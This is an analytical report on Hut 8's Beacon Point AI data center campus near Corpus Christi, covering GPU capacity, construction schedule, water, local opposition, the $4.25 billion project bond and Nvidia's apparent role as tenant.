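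Press reports have put the number of chips at Beacon Point in the hundreds of thousands, which is consistent with a rough estimate from the site's IT capacity. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and draws about 120 kilowatts. That is about 1.67 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the rack's other processors and networking. At that rate, the site's 704 megawatts would power about 422,000 GPUs.

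The GB200 is no longer Nvidia's newest design, and the first hall will not open until 2027. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack also holds 72 GPUs but uses considerably more power, about 190 to 230 kilowatts by outside estimates. The last column of the table allows 10% for the electricity used by storage and networking equipment outside these racks.

| Rack | Power per rack | GPUs in 704 MW | GPUs after setting aside 10% |
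|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 120 kW | 422,000 | 380,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, low estimate | 190 kW | 267,000 | 240,000 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, high estimate | 230 kW | 220,000 | 198,000 |

The press figure is therefore plausible for the whole campus, although the total may be closer to 200,000 GPUs than 400,000. A lower count would not mean less computing power, because each newer GPU does more work. Half the campus would hold about 100,000 to 190,000 GPUs.

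### The contractors and the schedule

Jacobs, an engineering company, leads construction of the first phase. King & Spalding (2026) describes Jacobs's contract as a "multi-billion dollar construction agreement", and Baxtel lists the company as the lead for engineering, procurement and construction management, which means it coordinates design, equipment purchases and the work of other contractors. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, supports the systems that keep the computers running.

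On the May call, Hut 8 said it had signed all the major contracts and ordered all the equipment with long delivery times for River Bend and the first phase of Beacon Point. In July it said it had procured this equipment for the second phase too. These orders reduce one of the main risks, since large transformers and switchgear can take years to arrive. The equipment could still come late, however, and there may not be enough electricians to install it.

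Hut 8 aims for first power in the first quarter of 2027. The first data hall is due two quarters later, which gives engineers time to test the electrical and cooling systems. The first hall of the second phase should follow in the second quarter of 2028. Each phase has several halls, so the buildings will be completed after their first halls.

Little public information is available about construction progress. On June 8, KRIS 6 News reported that construction had no firm start date. By July 20, Hut 8 said that it had started building and was preparing the site for the second phase, and that first power was still on schedule. Gonzales flew over the property that month and described crews clearing land.

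On the August call, Hut 8 said that workers at River Bend had begun putting up structural steel in early June, about a year before the first hall there is due. Beacon Point's first hall is due one quarter later, so at the same pace its steel would have started going up around September. On the call, Genoot discussed Beacon Point's new lease rather than its construction.

Hut 8 (2026) published its third-quarter results on November 4, and Quartr's summary of them still gave the third quarter of 2027 as the date for the first hall. Hut 8 does not appear to have announced a steel or foundation milestone for Beacon Point. The schedule may be on track, but outsiders have little evidence beyond the company's statements.

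Investors have noticed that Hut 8 is new to this kind of work. Mark Eidelman, its head of investor relations, acknowledged on the August call that it had not yet delivered projects of this scale, on this timeline, for customers of this quality. Genoot replied that Hut 8 had repeatedly brought industrial-scale sites into operation. That experience is relevant to the substation and grid connection, but less so to the inside of the building, because bitcoin machines need much simpler cooling and can tolerate interruptions that would be costly for AI customers. A delay would also affect the project's lenders, who depend on the rent.

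### Water in a region that is short of it

The Corpus Christi area was under stage 3 drought restrictions when Hut 8 presented its plans in June, and local leaders warned that the region might struggle to meet water demand by December. Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, and large ones can use millions of gallons a day. Hut 8 plans a closed-loop cooling system, in which the same water circulates through sealed pipes.

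Hailey Miller told KRIS 6 News that the cooling system would hold about 1.8 million gallons of water, trucked in from outside Nueces County. Filling it would take about 300 tanker trips at 6,000 gallons each, and the water should last four to seven years. Miller also said Hut 8 would never use municipal water for cooling, even in an emergency.

Sinks and toilets would use up to 10,000 gallons of municipal water a day. The May report by KRIS 6 News applies that figure to each phase, so the finished campus could use about 20,000 gallons a day. At 10,000 gallons a day, one phase's restrooms would use as much water in six months as its cooling system holds. If Hut 8 keeps to this design, direct water use will be small for an industrial site of this size.

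Because the cooling system avoids evaporation, the site must rely on fans and perhaps chillers, which make noise and use more electricity on hot days. The power stations that supply the campus may also use water, which Hut 8's figures don't include.

Gonzales raised a different objection, telling Guajardo that wastewater from the site would probably go to the nearby O.N. Stevens plant. That seems mistaken, because the plant produces drinking water and does not treat sewage. It is still fair to ask where the old cooling water will go when Hut 8 replaces it, since water in such cooling systems usually contains chemicals that prevent corrosion.

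### Jobs and taxes

Hut 8 estimated that each of the campus's two phases would create 945 construction jobs and 115 permanent jobs, KRIS 6 News reported in May. In June the station reported about 1,900 construction jobs and more than 200 permanent jobs. These figures are close to double the earlier ones, so they must cover the whole campus. The permanent jobs include engineers, welders and technicians who maintain the cooling equipment.

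The May report also put the investment at about $8.5 billion per phase. That is roughly $74 million per permanent job. Data centers generally employ few people for their cost, so the local economic case depends more on tax revenue than on employment.

The June article by KRIS 6 News contradicts itself on tax abatements, which are temporary reductions in property tax. Its text says Hut 8 declined to answer whether it had requested or received any, but its list of key facts says the company had done neither. County Judge Connie Scott, the chief elected official of Nueces County, said the county could not have granted an abatement because its abatement policy was out of date.

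Scott's explanation makes a county abatement before June unlikely, but it does not rule out a later one or help from another public body. Texas also exempts qualifying data centers from state sales tax on much of their equipment, which could save a great deal of money because the site's chips are expensive. The tenant pays the property taxes under the triple-net leases, so any abatement would mainly benefit Nvidia rather than Hut 8.

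### Objections from the neighbors

Some homes in Calallen could be just feet from the data center, according to *Calallen residents worry proposed Hut 8 AI data center will bring noise* (Molina, 2026). Residents told Molina they worried about noise, where the water would come from, strain on the grid and further development in the area. Gonzales also listed light pollution as a concern.

In August, Hut 8 presented its plans to the Calallen school board. KRIS 6 News reported that one resident objected more to the site being near a grade school than to it being near home. Another speaker blamed noise pollution for migraines and headaches. Beacon Point had no computers running at the time, so that complaint must have been about either construction or a different site.

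Hut 8 says that it designed the campus to keep noise low and that construction traffic will follow county guidelines. It has also promised public information sessions and tours. Noise is harder to judge than water use because it depends on the number of fans, the backup generators and the distance to the nearest homes. A decibel limit at the property line, with independent measurements, would give residents a firmer commitment than a general assurance.

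The project has local supporters too. Hut 8's August news release included favorable statements from the Calallen school superintendent, the county sheriff and the president of Del Mar College, who expects the data center campus to create technical careers for students. Hut 8 chose which statements to include, so they are a poor guide to local opinion overall.

The site is outside Robstown's city limits, so the project needs no approval from the city or the county, according to KRIS 6 News. Opponents therefore have little formal power over it, though residents can press Hut 8 for stricter commitments or ask state politicians to intervene.

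## How Hut 8 pays for construction and what it earns

Hut 8 is building the first half of Beacon Point with borrowed money. Its subsidiary Beacon Point DC LLC sold $4.25 billion of notes in June 2026 and will repay them with the tenant's rent from the first lease. If the project fails, the lenders can take the subsidiary's assets, but they have no claim on the rest of Hut 8.

### Borrowing through a subsidiary

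Bankers call this project finance, and developers have long used it for power stations and toll roads. The developer sets up a company whose only business is one project. That company borrows the construction money and pledges the building and its income to the lenders. Rent goes to debt payments first, and the developer receives what remains. Lenders therefore care more about the lease than about the developer's accounts.

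Hut 8 could hardly have borrowed this much on its own credit, because interest on the notes is about $260 million a year and the whole company's annualized first-quarter revenue was about $284 million.

According to Hut 8 (2026), the proceeds will pay for the six-hall building and its substation, fund reserves for debt payments and cover fees. The company doesn't expect to issue new shares for the project.

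The notes probably cover nearly all of the construction cost. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8 on both of its data center bonds, put borrowing at 95% of project cost for the earlier River Bend bond but gave no percentage for Beacon Point. The Beacon Point notes come to about $12.1 million per megawatt of IT capacity, compared with $13.3 million at River Bend.

The $8.5 billion that KRIS 6 News reported as the investment per phase is more likely the cost of both phases together, since it is exactly twice the $4.25 billion bond. If each phase cost $8.5 billion, the bond would cover only half of the first, yet Hut 8 describes its financing model as "fully funded at the project level".

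### The terms of the notes

The notes carry interest of 6.129% and mature in November 2042. The subsidiary pays only interest until May 2030, when it begins repaying the principal. The first data hall is due in the third quarter of 2027, so the subsidiary will owe more than a year of interest, over $300 million, before it receives any rent. It will presumably pay this interest out of the bond proceeds.

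From 2030 the debt works like a mortgage, with each payment covering interest and some principal. Many corporate bonds instead repay all the principal when they mature, and the borrower usually has to sell a new bond to raise the money. That would be dangerous at Beacon Point, because the debt matures near the end of the 15-year base term, when the tenant may be leaving. With gradual repayment, the lenders don't need the tenant to renew, but they have little slack because the debt lasts about as long as the committed rent.

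Investors judge a bond's price by its spread, the extra interest it pays over US government bonds (Treasuries). The spread here was 1.65 percentage points, which implies that Treasuries yielded about 4.48% at the time.

### Why the notes rate well below the tenant

Moody's rated the notes Baa2, equivalent to BBB on the scale other agencies use. Hut 8 says the tenant is rated AA− or higher, so the notes are rated at least five steps below the company that will pay the rent.

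Clifford Chance explains that the tenant's credit and any guarantee set a ceiling on the rating. Agencies then lower the rating for structural weaknesses, such as the risk that the developer never finishes the building or cannot refinance the debt. The Beacon Point notes need no refinancing, so construction risk is the most likely reason for most of the gap. Until the building is ready, lenders depend on Hut 8 and its contractors, and the tenant's wealth gives them little protection.

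A bond for Hyperion, a data center project for Meta, supports this explanation. S&P rated it A+, one step below Meta, according to slides from Columbia Business School. Meta is developing that project and bears the risk of cost overruns. Hut 8, rather than the tenant, is developing Beacon Point, and it has never finished an AI campus of this size. The comparison is limited evidence because it covers only two bonds, rated by different agencies. If construction risk is the main problem, Moody's could raise its rating once the building is open and the tenant is paying rent.

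Hut 8 calls the notes the largest, highest-rated and "tightest-priced" investment-grade bond, but only among construction financings with a single sponsor. Hyperion's $27.3 billion bond was more than six times larger and had a better rating.

### How the cost compares with River Bend and Nvidia

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Point, first phase | $4.25 billion | 6.129% | 2042 |
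| River Bend | $3.25 billion | 6.192% | 2042 |
| Nvidia | $4.0 billion | 4.95% | 2036 |
| Nvidia | $3.0 billion | 5.55% | 2046 |

Hut 8 closed the River Bend bond sale at the end of April. The interest rates on its two bonds differ by only 0.06 percentage points, but Treasury yields rose by about 0.14 points between the sales. The spread over Treasury yields fell from 1.85 points to 1.65, which on $4.25 billion saves about $8.5 million a year at first.

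S&P and Fitch rated the River Bend notes BBB−, one step below Moody's rating for Beacon Point. Part of that gap may reflect the different agencies, so the spread is better evidence that investors preferred the Beacon Point bond. They may have preferred a strong company as the tenant to a neocloud backed by Google's guarantee, and they had already seen Hut 8 sell one such bond. The small difference suggests that investors consider a strong guarantor nearly as good as a strong tenant.

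Nvidia borrows more cheaply than either project. Nvidia (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that it sold $25 billion of bonds in June, in seven parts with different maturities. The Beacon Point notes pay 1.88 percentage points more than the shortest part, due in 2028, 1.18 points more than the part due in 2036, and 0.58 points more than the part due in 2046. A press figure for the spread over Nvidia's debt therefore means little without the maturity of the Nvidia bonds used in the comparison.

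Nvidia's 2036 bonds are the fairest comparison for the Beacon Point notes. The notes repay principal gradually, so if the payments are equal, the average dollar is repaid after about 11 years, well before 2042. Interpolating between Nvidia's 2036 and 2046 bonds gives an 11-year rate of about 5%, so the premium on the notes is a little over 1.1 percentage points. Over the life of the notes, that adds roughly $500 million in interest.

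The rating gap probably doesn't explain the whole premium. According to Columbia Business School, the Hyperion bond yielded 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's own debt at issue, about the same premium, although it was rated only one step lower. Large institutions bought both bonds in private sales, which makes the bonds harder to resell, so investors want extra interest. Sellers may also have offered more interest than they needed to while such bonds were new. The Hyperion bond's price soon rose from 100 to 110, which cut its yield from 6.58% to 5.68%.

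### Whether the rent covers the debt

Lenders compare the income available each year with the debt payments due, and call the result the coverage ratio. At exactly 1, every dollar of rent goes to the lenders. An illustrative calculation can assume equal half-yearly payments from May 2030 to November 2042, or 26 in all. The size of each payment is:

P × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−26)

Here P is the $4.25 billion borrowed and i is 3.0645%, half the annual interest rate. Each payment is about $240 million, or $479 million a year.

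| Year of the first lease | Rent | Debt payments | Coverage ratio | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, interest only | $527 million | $260 million | 2.02 | $267 million |
| 3 | $559 million | $479 million | 1.17 | $80 million |
| 8 | $648 million | $479 million | 1.35 | $169 million |
| 15 | $797 million | $479 million | 1.66 | $318 million |

Coverage is thinnest in the third year, around the time repayments begin. A ratio of 1.17 means the rent could fall about 14% short before it no longer covered the payments. That margin would be narrow for a hotel or an office block with many small tenants, but it is more comfortable here because one company with very strong finances owes a fixed rent and also pays the running costs.

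The actual repayment schedule may differ. For example, the subsidiary could have agreed to payments that rise 3% a year, as the rent does. Coverage would then stay at about 1.37, and payments in the first full year would total about $410 million.

The tenant's credit lets Hut 8's subsidiary borrow more against the lease. If a weaker tenant had signed the same lease and lenders had wanted 9% interest, equal payments would, by the same calculation, come to about $561 million a year, slightly more than the third-year rent. To keep coverage at 1.17, the subsidiary could have borrowed only about $3.6 billion, and Hut 8 would have had to find the other $600 million or so itself.

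### What Hut 8 earns

Hut 8 expects each Beacon Point lease to produce an average of $655 million a year in net operating income (NOI), or $1.31 billion for the campus. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) notes that standard US accounting rules do not define NOI. It leaves out interest, principal repayments, depreciation, income tax and the cost of running Hut 8 itself.

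Debt payments would reduce Hut 8's earnings the most. If the payments are equal, the first phase's lenders would receive about $7.1 billion. Bond proceeds would probably cover the interest due before the building opens, so about $6.8 billion would come out of the rent. Hut 8 would keep about $3 billion of the first lease's $9.8 billion before tax and overheads. That averages roughly $200 million a year, less than a third of the NOI it advertises.

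It would still be a very good return if Hut 8 has put little of its own money into the building. Hut 8 will also own the building free of debt at the end of 2042. If the tenant renewed on the expected terms, the first renewal year would bring in $821 million with no payments due on these notes, about four times the average surplus during the base term. A large part of what Hut 8's shareholders stand to gain therefore depends on the renewal options, which lenders can ignore.

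### Paying for the second phase

Hut 8 does not appear to have announced a bond for the second phase of the campus. Its August results release, *Power-first execution model compounds* (2026), lists $7.5 billion of project bonds, which is the total for River Bend and the first phase alone. The summary of its November results release refers to greater "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity", meaning money raised without issuing shares. Lenders have therefore probably promised more credit, and some of it may be for the second phase.

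The most likely outcome is a second bond like the first, because the tenant and rent are the same. But Hut 8 had already begun preparing the site and securing equipment in July, so it has probably been using its own cash or short-term loans so far. It did something similar in Louisiana. Chowdhry (2026) reported in Pulse 2.0 that Hut 8 used the River Bend notes to recover about $184 million it had already put into the project.

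Until a long-term loan is in place, Hut 8 bears the risk that interest rates rise. If a second $4.25 billion bond had an interest rate one percentage point higher than the first, equal annual payments would rise from $479 million to about $507 million, and coverage in the third year would fall to 1.10.

### Results and the share price

The AI leases hardly show in Hut 8's results so far because no tenant has moved in. The August release reported $8.1 billion in cash, restricted cash and bitcoin at the end of June. Hut 8 had raised $7.5 billion from the two bonds in the preceding two months, so most of the total is probably money it can spend only on construction.

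*Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results* (Griffin, 2026) reports third-quarter earnings of $0.98 a share, when analysts had expected a loss of $0.72. Revenue was $71 million, below the $76 million forecast and almost unchanged from the first quarter. A profit that large on flat revenue must have come mostly from something other than sales. Changes in the value of Hut 8's bitcoin are a plausible source, and its mining subsidiary made a $126 million profit in the same quarter.

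Hut 8's shares have reacted more to leases than to earnings. AllInvestView's *Hut 8 Corp. Q1 2026 Earnings Recap* (2026) reports that they rose 25.7% after the first Beacon Point lease, less than the jump of more than 30% before the market opened. Hut 8 published its first-quarter results the same day, but revenue missed forecasts by almost 10%, so the lease better explains the rise.

The second lease was worth as much as the first, yet the shares rose only about 5% in early trading. Investors had probably expected it, because they already knew that the campus had room for another 352 megawatts and that Hut 8 had found a strong tenant for the first half. If so, the rise in May included some of the value of the July lease.

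### The December lease

Hut 8's shares rose nearly 10% before the market opened on December 1, when the company announced its $7.2 billion lease with an AI developer, according to Reuters' *American Bitcoin shares jump on US$460 million Hut 8 mining-site deal* (2026). The lease raised Hut 8's expected average net operating income to about $2.2 billion a year. Beacon Point accounts for roughly 60% of that, down from almost three quarters before the deal.

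The new tenant will pay considerably more rent per megawatt than Nvidia. If the 3% increases start in the second year, its first-year rent is about $307 million, or $1.54 million per megawatt of utility capacity, compared with $1.05 million at Beacon Point. The new tenant's site already has electricity, and Hut 8 aims to finish the data center there in the second quarter of 2027, so the tenant may be paying more to get it sooner. It may also be a riskier tenant, as neither Reuters nor EconoTimes mentions a credit rating or a guarantee.

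Jacobs leads construction at Beacon Point, but a Hut 8 affiliate will design and build this data center. EconoTimes reports that Hut 8 expects to meet its obligations from the parent company's funds or the project's cash flow, without issuing shares.

EconoTimes also noticed the unexplained $1.6 billion in Hut 8's $35.4 billion total for its base-term leases. The total including renewals has no such gap, so some rent from optional renewals may have become committed. Adding a sixteenth year to the base term of both Beacon Point leases would add $1.64 billion, almost exactly the unexplained amount. But other changes could produce a similar figure, and Hut 8 does not appear to have announced any.

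### What could go wrong for Hut 8

Hut 8's announcement of the notes warns of cost overruns, delays, reliance on contractors and the company's limited operating history. These risks are real at Beacon Point, although most company announcements include similar lists.

If construction cost 10% more than the amount borrowed, the shortfall would be about $425 million, or two years of Hut 8's average surplus from the first phase. The lenders cannot make Hut 8 repay the notes. Hut 8 would probably cover the shortfall anyway, unless it were enormous, because abandoning the project would mean losing the building and about $3 billion of future cash.

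A six-month delay would hold back about $264 million of rent while $130 million of interest came due, and Hut 8 might also owe the tenant damages. But if the first hall opens on time, the subsidiary will collect rent for more than two years before it owes any principal, so a delay of a few months should not cause a default as long as the reserves can cover the interest.

Delays at several sites would be harder to manage. Hut 8 has never finished a project of this kind, and it has three due within about six months. It plans to deliver the first capacity at River Bend and complete the December project in the second quarter of 2027, then open Beacon Point's first hall in the third quarter.

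Once the campus is running, Hut 8 will depend on one company for all of Beacon Point's rent. If that company stopped paying, a replacement tenant would need to pay about $113 per kilowatt per month to cover the first phase's illustrative debt payments. The lease starts at $125 and reaches about $153 by its eighth year. If market rents were then about a quarter below the contract rent, a new tenant's rent would still cover the debt payments, but Hut 8 would earn nothing from the building. If rents fell further, or the building stood empty for long, the lenders could take it.

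## Why Nvidia took the lease itself

Nvidia normally sells chips and leaves its customers to find buildings for them. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that "we don't own a cloud ourselves". But if the press reports are right, Nvidia owes 15 years of rent on a campus that other companies will use.

Nvidia has not confirmed or explained the lease. In August, on the call and in its quarterly filing, it gave its reasons for securing data center sites in general. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a blog post about the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, gives the fullest account. Nvidia published these reasons after the Beacon Point leases and was partly answering critics, so they may not be exactly why it chose the Texas site.

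### Chips need powered sites

Nvidia warned in its filing that a shortage of land, power, buildings or capital could reduce its future revenue. On the August call, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said that customers must now secure a site before they can install the technology, and that sites are often two or three years from being ready, so Nvidia gets involved earlier. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Huang had resigned before the next results in November.

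Press accounts of the deal also give access to electricity as the reason. Delo.ua's *Nvidia орендує дата-центр у Техасі за $50 млрд*, a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times story, describes guaranteed access to the grid as the site's main advantage. *500亿美元得州数据中心神秘租户身份揭晓* (钟, 2026) reports that an unnamed executive familiar with the deal said Nvidia had used its money to force open the door to electricity.

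A powered site is worth a lot to Nvidia because of the chips it will hold. Nvidia expects each generation of chips at PORTS-Pike to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion from 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity. At the same rate, Beacon Point's 704 megawatts would bring in $25 billion to $33 billion. Kress expects Nvidia's gross margin to be 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028. At that margin, filling Beacon Point once would earn Nvidia roughly $18 billion to $24 billion in gross profit, about as much as the rent for the whole base term.

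This comparison overstates the benefit if Nvidia could have sold the same chips elsewhere. For now it probably could, because Kress said supply would limit sales until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. Beacon Point's first data hall is due before then.

The site should matter more once Nvidia has more chips to place. By late July it had committed to pay its suppliers $279 billion, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, with nearly all of it due by January 2029. The second half of Beacon Point should start opening in the second quarter of 2028. If suppliers deliver and customers have nowhere to install the chips, Nvidia could be left with expensive inventory.

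Analysts disagree about how scarce sites still are. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) argue in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that the main limit on AI computing was data center capacity in 2025 and chip production by early 2026, and that financing was becoming one of the largest obstacles by mid-2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that advises lenders on AI debt, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. If they are right, a shortage of sites alone doesn't explain why Nvidia signed the lease, because its customers could have rented the sites themselves if landlords and lenders had trusted them to pay.

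### Many customers lack the credit

Nvidia says in its filing that it took the lease partly because it believes neoclouds and AI developers have strong demand for computing but cannot yet secure long-term infrastructure contracts or investment-grade financing. It expects large cloud companies and other investment-grade businesses to keep finding their own sites.

Nishball and colleagues describe a circular problem for new neoclouds. Lenders want a contract or guarantee from a company with a strong credit rating. Shareholders want customers and lenders in place before they invest, and data center owners want the same before they rent out space. A company with strong credit can solve the problem by promising to pay if the neocloud does not.

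CoreWeave's borrowing costs show how much such a promise can save. The company pays about 10% on ordinary five-year bonds but 5.9% on part of a loan backed by Meta, a saving of about 40%. 钟 reports that bankers estimate a large technology company's guarantee cuts financing costs roughly in half. The Beacon Point notes pay 6.129%, which is much closer to CoreWeave's backed rate than to its ordinary one, although they are a different kind of debt.

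The developers at the end of the chain have the same difficulty. 张 notes in *从卖芯片到租机房，英伟达500亿数据中心租约曝光* that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending cash quickly and would struggle to earn an investment-grade rating on their own. Nishball and colleagues report that Nvidia is rated AA by one agency and Aa2 by another, which fits Hut 8's description of its tenant as rated AA− or higher.

These customers already matter to Nvidia's sales. Kress expects the AI developers that Nvidia supports financially to account for about a quarter of its business next year. The part of its data center business that includes neoclouds grew 138% in a year, compared with 102% for the part that serves the largest cloud companies.

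Nishball and colleagues give another reason, which Nvidia states less directly. The largest cloud companies design their own chips, so Nvidia would be safer with a broader set of buyers. Helping neoclouds grow would give it more customers without competing chips.

The weak credit of neoclouds best explains why Nvidia signed the lease itself. Hut 8 had already found the land and the grid connection, and it could have leased the campus to a neocloud if lenders had been willing to rely on one to pay the rent.

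### Keeping the site for Nvidia hardware

A data center building can last for several generations of chips, so Nvidia commits to a site once and customers can then upgrade the hardware inside repeatedly. Nvidia calls this "the essential economic point" of the Ohio deal. The Ohio campus must use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

Nobody has disclosed such a condition at Beacon Point. As the tenant, Nvidia may not need one from Hut 8, because it can include one in its agreement with whoever uses the space. The DSX design also favors Nvidia's hardware, though a liquid-cooled building with this much power could probably hold other chips after some changes.

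If the users replaced their chips every five years, they would buy three sets during the base term. Even at $25 billion a set, that would be $75 billion of sales. Nvidia might have won much of that business anyway, but a site reserved for its hardware would make it harder for a competitor to win the second and third orders.

Nvidia would lose some of this control if it transferred the lease to another company. The new tenant could choose different chips when the first set wore out, unless the transfer terms or a separate supply contract prevented it.

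### Google's support for rival chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and has been using its credit to help other companies lease data centers. By July it had guaranteed $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it did not own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier, according to The Next Web. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* reports that Fluidstack rents five US sites with about 1.4 gigawatts of IT capacity, and that Google guarantees the lease at every one.

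Hut 8 had already used this arrangement at River Bend, in a lease it announced about five months before the first Beacon Point lease. Yellow's *Why Google Is Backing Hut 8’s 245MW* describes Google's support for Fluidstack's lease there.

The idea that Nvidia is responding to Google's guarantees comes from the press, which compared the two companies' use of credit when the lease became public. Nvidia does not mention the guarantees in its blog post. Google's guarantees did grow quickly just before Nvidia signed, and the exclusivity condition in Ohio would keep Google's TPUs out of that site. But Nvidia had other reasons to act then, and a company guaranteeing $105 billion would probably ask for exclusivity even without a strong rival.

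AMD, another Nvidia competitor, had been making similar promises since 2025. According to Nishball and colleagues, it offered to rent back computing capacity from cloud companies that bought its chips if those companies could not find enough customers. At least two of Nvidia's competitors were therefore making financial commitments to get their chips installed.

Nvidia's customers are also developing alternatives to its chips. On the August call, an analyst asked why Nvidia was helping OpenAI and Anthropic when both were designing their own. Huang replied that such chips often serve one purpose or one cloud, while Nvidia's systems can run any model in any cloud. He predicted that both companies would remain customers for a long time. If he is right, Nvidia has less need to reserve sites for its hardware, but its insistence on exclusivity in Ohio suggests that it did not want to depend on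 that prediction.

### The leases in Nvidia's filing

Nvidia's filing for the quarter ended July 26, 2026 contains an entry that closely matches Beacon Point. The "Additional Commitments" table in Note 10 lists $20 billion of data center leases that are for third parties and have not started. The leases run for about 15 years and should begin in fiscal 2028 and 2029, depending on construction. Nvidia expects to reassign them to other companies. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress describing the leases in the same way.

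Nvidia does not name the campus, the landlord or the companies that will take over the leases. The details nevertheless fit.

| | Leases in Nvidia's filing | Beacon Point |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $20 billion | $19.6 billion over the base terms |
| Length | About 15 years | 15 years |
| Start | Between February 2027 and January 2029 | First halls due in the third quarter of 2027 and the second quarter of 2028 |
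| Signed | By July 26, 2026 | Announced on May 6 and July 20, 2026 |
| Intended user | Third parties | Lambda for about half, according to press reports |

The yearly payments are similar too. Nvidia lists nothing for fiscal 2028, $1 billion in each of the next three years and $17 billion after that. If rent on each half of Beacon Point began when that half's first hall opened, it would be at most about $300 million in fiscal 2028, which rounds to zero in billions, then about $1 billion in each of the next three years and a little over $16 billion after that. Rounding could explain the difference between the final amounts, as could rent that starts one hall at a time.

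If the $20 billion includes Beacon Point, that lease accounts for nearly all of it. Even if the figure was rounded down from about $20.5 billion, other leases would make up at most $900 million. The amount matches the committed rent rather than the $50.2 billion total, as expected under US accounting rules, which exclude renewals unless the tenant is reasonably certain to use them.

The entry is strong evidence that Nvidia is Hut 8's tenant, and unlike the newspaper reports, it does not depend on unnamed sources. The length and timing of the lease could match by coincidence, because many data center leases run for 15 years and many sites will open in 2027 and 2028. But the amount matches too, and Nvidia could hardly omit a $19.6 billion commitment from this filing.

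The same note lists another $25 billion of leases that have not started. They can last up to 20 years, and some do not begin until fiscal 2033. Nvidia plans to use most of this space itself for engineering, product design and testing, so counting both amounts as support for customers would be misleading.

### What Nvidia owes under each arrangement

Leasing a site is one of several ways Nvidia helps its customers obtain computing capacity. These arrangements are part of its commitments to suppliers and customers, which reached $540 billion by the October quarter, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The amounts in the table come from the August filing.

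| Arrangement | When Nvidia pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leasing a site for others | From the start of the lease, whether or not anyone uses the site | $20 billion |
| Guaranteeing another company's lease | If that company defaults | Up to $108.5 billion, including $105 billion in Ohio |
| Promising to buy cloud capacity | If the cloud company does not sell the capacity to others | $36 billion |
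| Buying shares | At the time of the investment | $99 billion invested and $25 billion promised |

A lease is the firmest of these commitments because the tenant owes rent even when the AI market is doing well, while a guarantor pays only if the tenant doesn't. Nvidia can recover the rent from whoever uses the site, but it has to find that user and collect the payments.

Nvidia's promises to buy cloud capacity usually last six years. Nvidia guarantees a neocloud a minimum price for part of its computing capacity and in return receives a share of the income above that minimum. The neocloud can sell the capacity to someone else whenever it finds a better price.

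Nishball and colleagues give an example in which the minimum is $3.68 per GPU per hour in the first year and customers pay $6.75. The neocloud keeps the first $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the remaining $3.07, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps the other $1.84. If the neocloud found no customers, Nvidia would have to rent the GPUs itself at $3.68.

Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, has a six-year, $4.88 billion commitment from Nvidia covering up to 40,000 GPUs. That averages about $2.33 per GPU per hour.

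These agreements help neoclouds borrow money for chips, but they are poorly suited to a 15-year data center lease. Nishball and colleagues found that neoclouds with Nvidia's promise still had difficulty securing a building, and that Nvidia had begun to back building leases as well. At Beacon Point, Nvidia went further and took the lease in its own name.

When Nvidia buys shares in a company, it risks only the money it invests, and it profits if the company grows. Kress said Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into leading AI developers. A company can use such an investment to pay rent, but the investment does not directly give its landlord a tenant with good credit.

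Nvidia is also trying to bring in other companies' money. In August it signed preliminary agreements with several large investment firms, which aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If this works, Nvidia may need to take fewer leases itself, though it may still promise to cover some losses if assets are worth less than expected.

### PORTS-Pike, a guarantee instead of a lease

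On August 17, about four weeks after the second Beacon Point lease, Nvidia (2026) announced its support for PORTS-Pike. The developer SB Energy will build and own the campus on and around a closed uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. OpenAI will lease the site for 20 years, and Nvidia will guarantee part of what OpenAI owes. Nvidia will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose existing investors include OpenAI and the Japanese group SoftBank.

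The guarantee covers 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity, about six times as much as Beacon Point. It takes effect in nine phases as SB Energy finishes the buildings, with the first due in fiscal 2029. Nvidia guarantees only specified parts of the lease and power payments, up to a total of $105 billion. That limit should fall as OpenAI pays, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

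According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, the contract is a "residual value guaranty", in which the guarantor promises that an asset will be worth at least an agreed minimum and pays any shortfall. The minimum in Ohio is based on the costs of the data center, its power and its transmission lines. If OpenAI left, SB Energy could probably reduce what Nvidia owed by quickly finding another good tenant. Nvidia argues that many companies could use the site because its chips can run many kinds of AI work.

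The limit in Ohio is about $25 million per megawatt of IT capacity, compared with $28 million of rent per megawatt at Beacon Point. Nvidia owes the full rent in Texas even if everything goes well, but it would reach the Ohio limit only if something went badly wrong. The Ohio limit also covers some power payments, which the Texas rent excludes.

Nvidia has an option to support about 3.75 more gigawatts at PORTS-Pike. Kress also said that Nvidia would provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of capacity for another leading AI developer, without naming it. If that developer is Anthropic, Beacon Point may be included in that capacity.

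### Why a lease may have suited Beacon Point better

Guaranteeing a customer's lease would have given lenders much of the same protection, as Google had shown at River Bend. Nvidia has not said why it became the tenant instead, but it may have wanted to secure the campus before it had settled on a user. A company can guarantee a lease only if someone else is ready to sign it. OpenAI was ready to sign in Ohio, but in Texas the reports of Lambda's contract with Anthropic came almost four months after the first lease.

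As the tenant, Nvidia also has rights that a guarantor normally would not. It can decide who uses the space, as far as the lease allows, and replace a user that fails. It also holds the renewal options.

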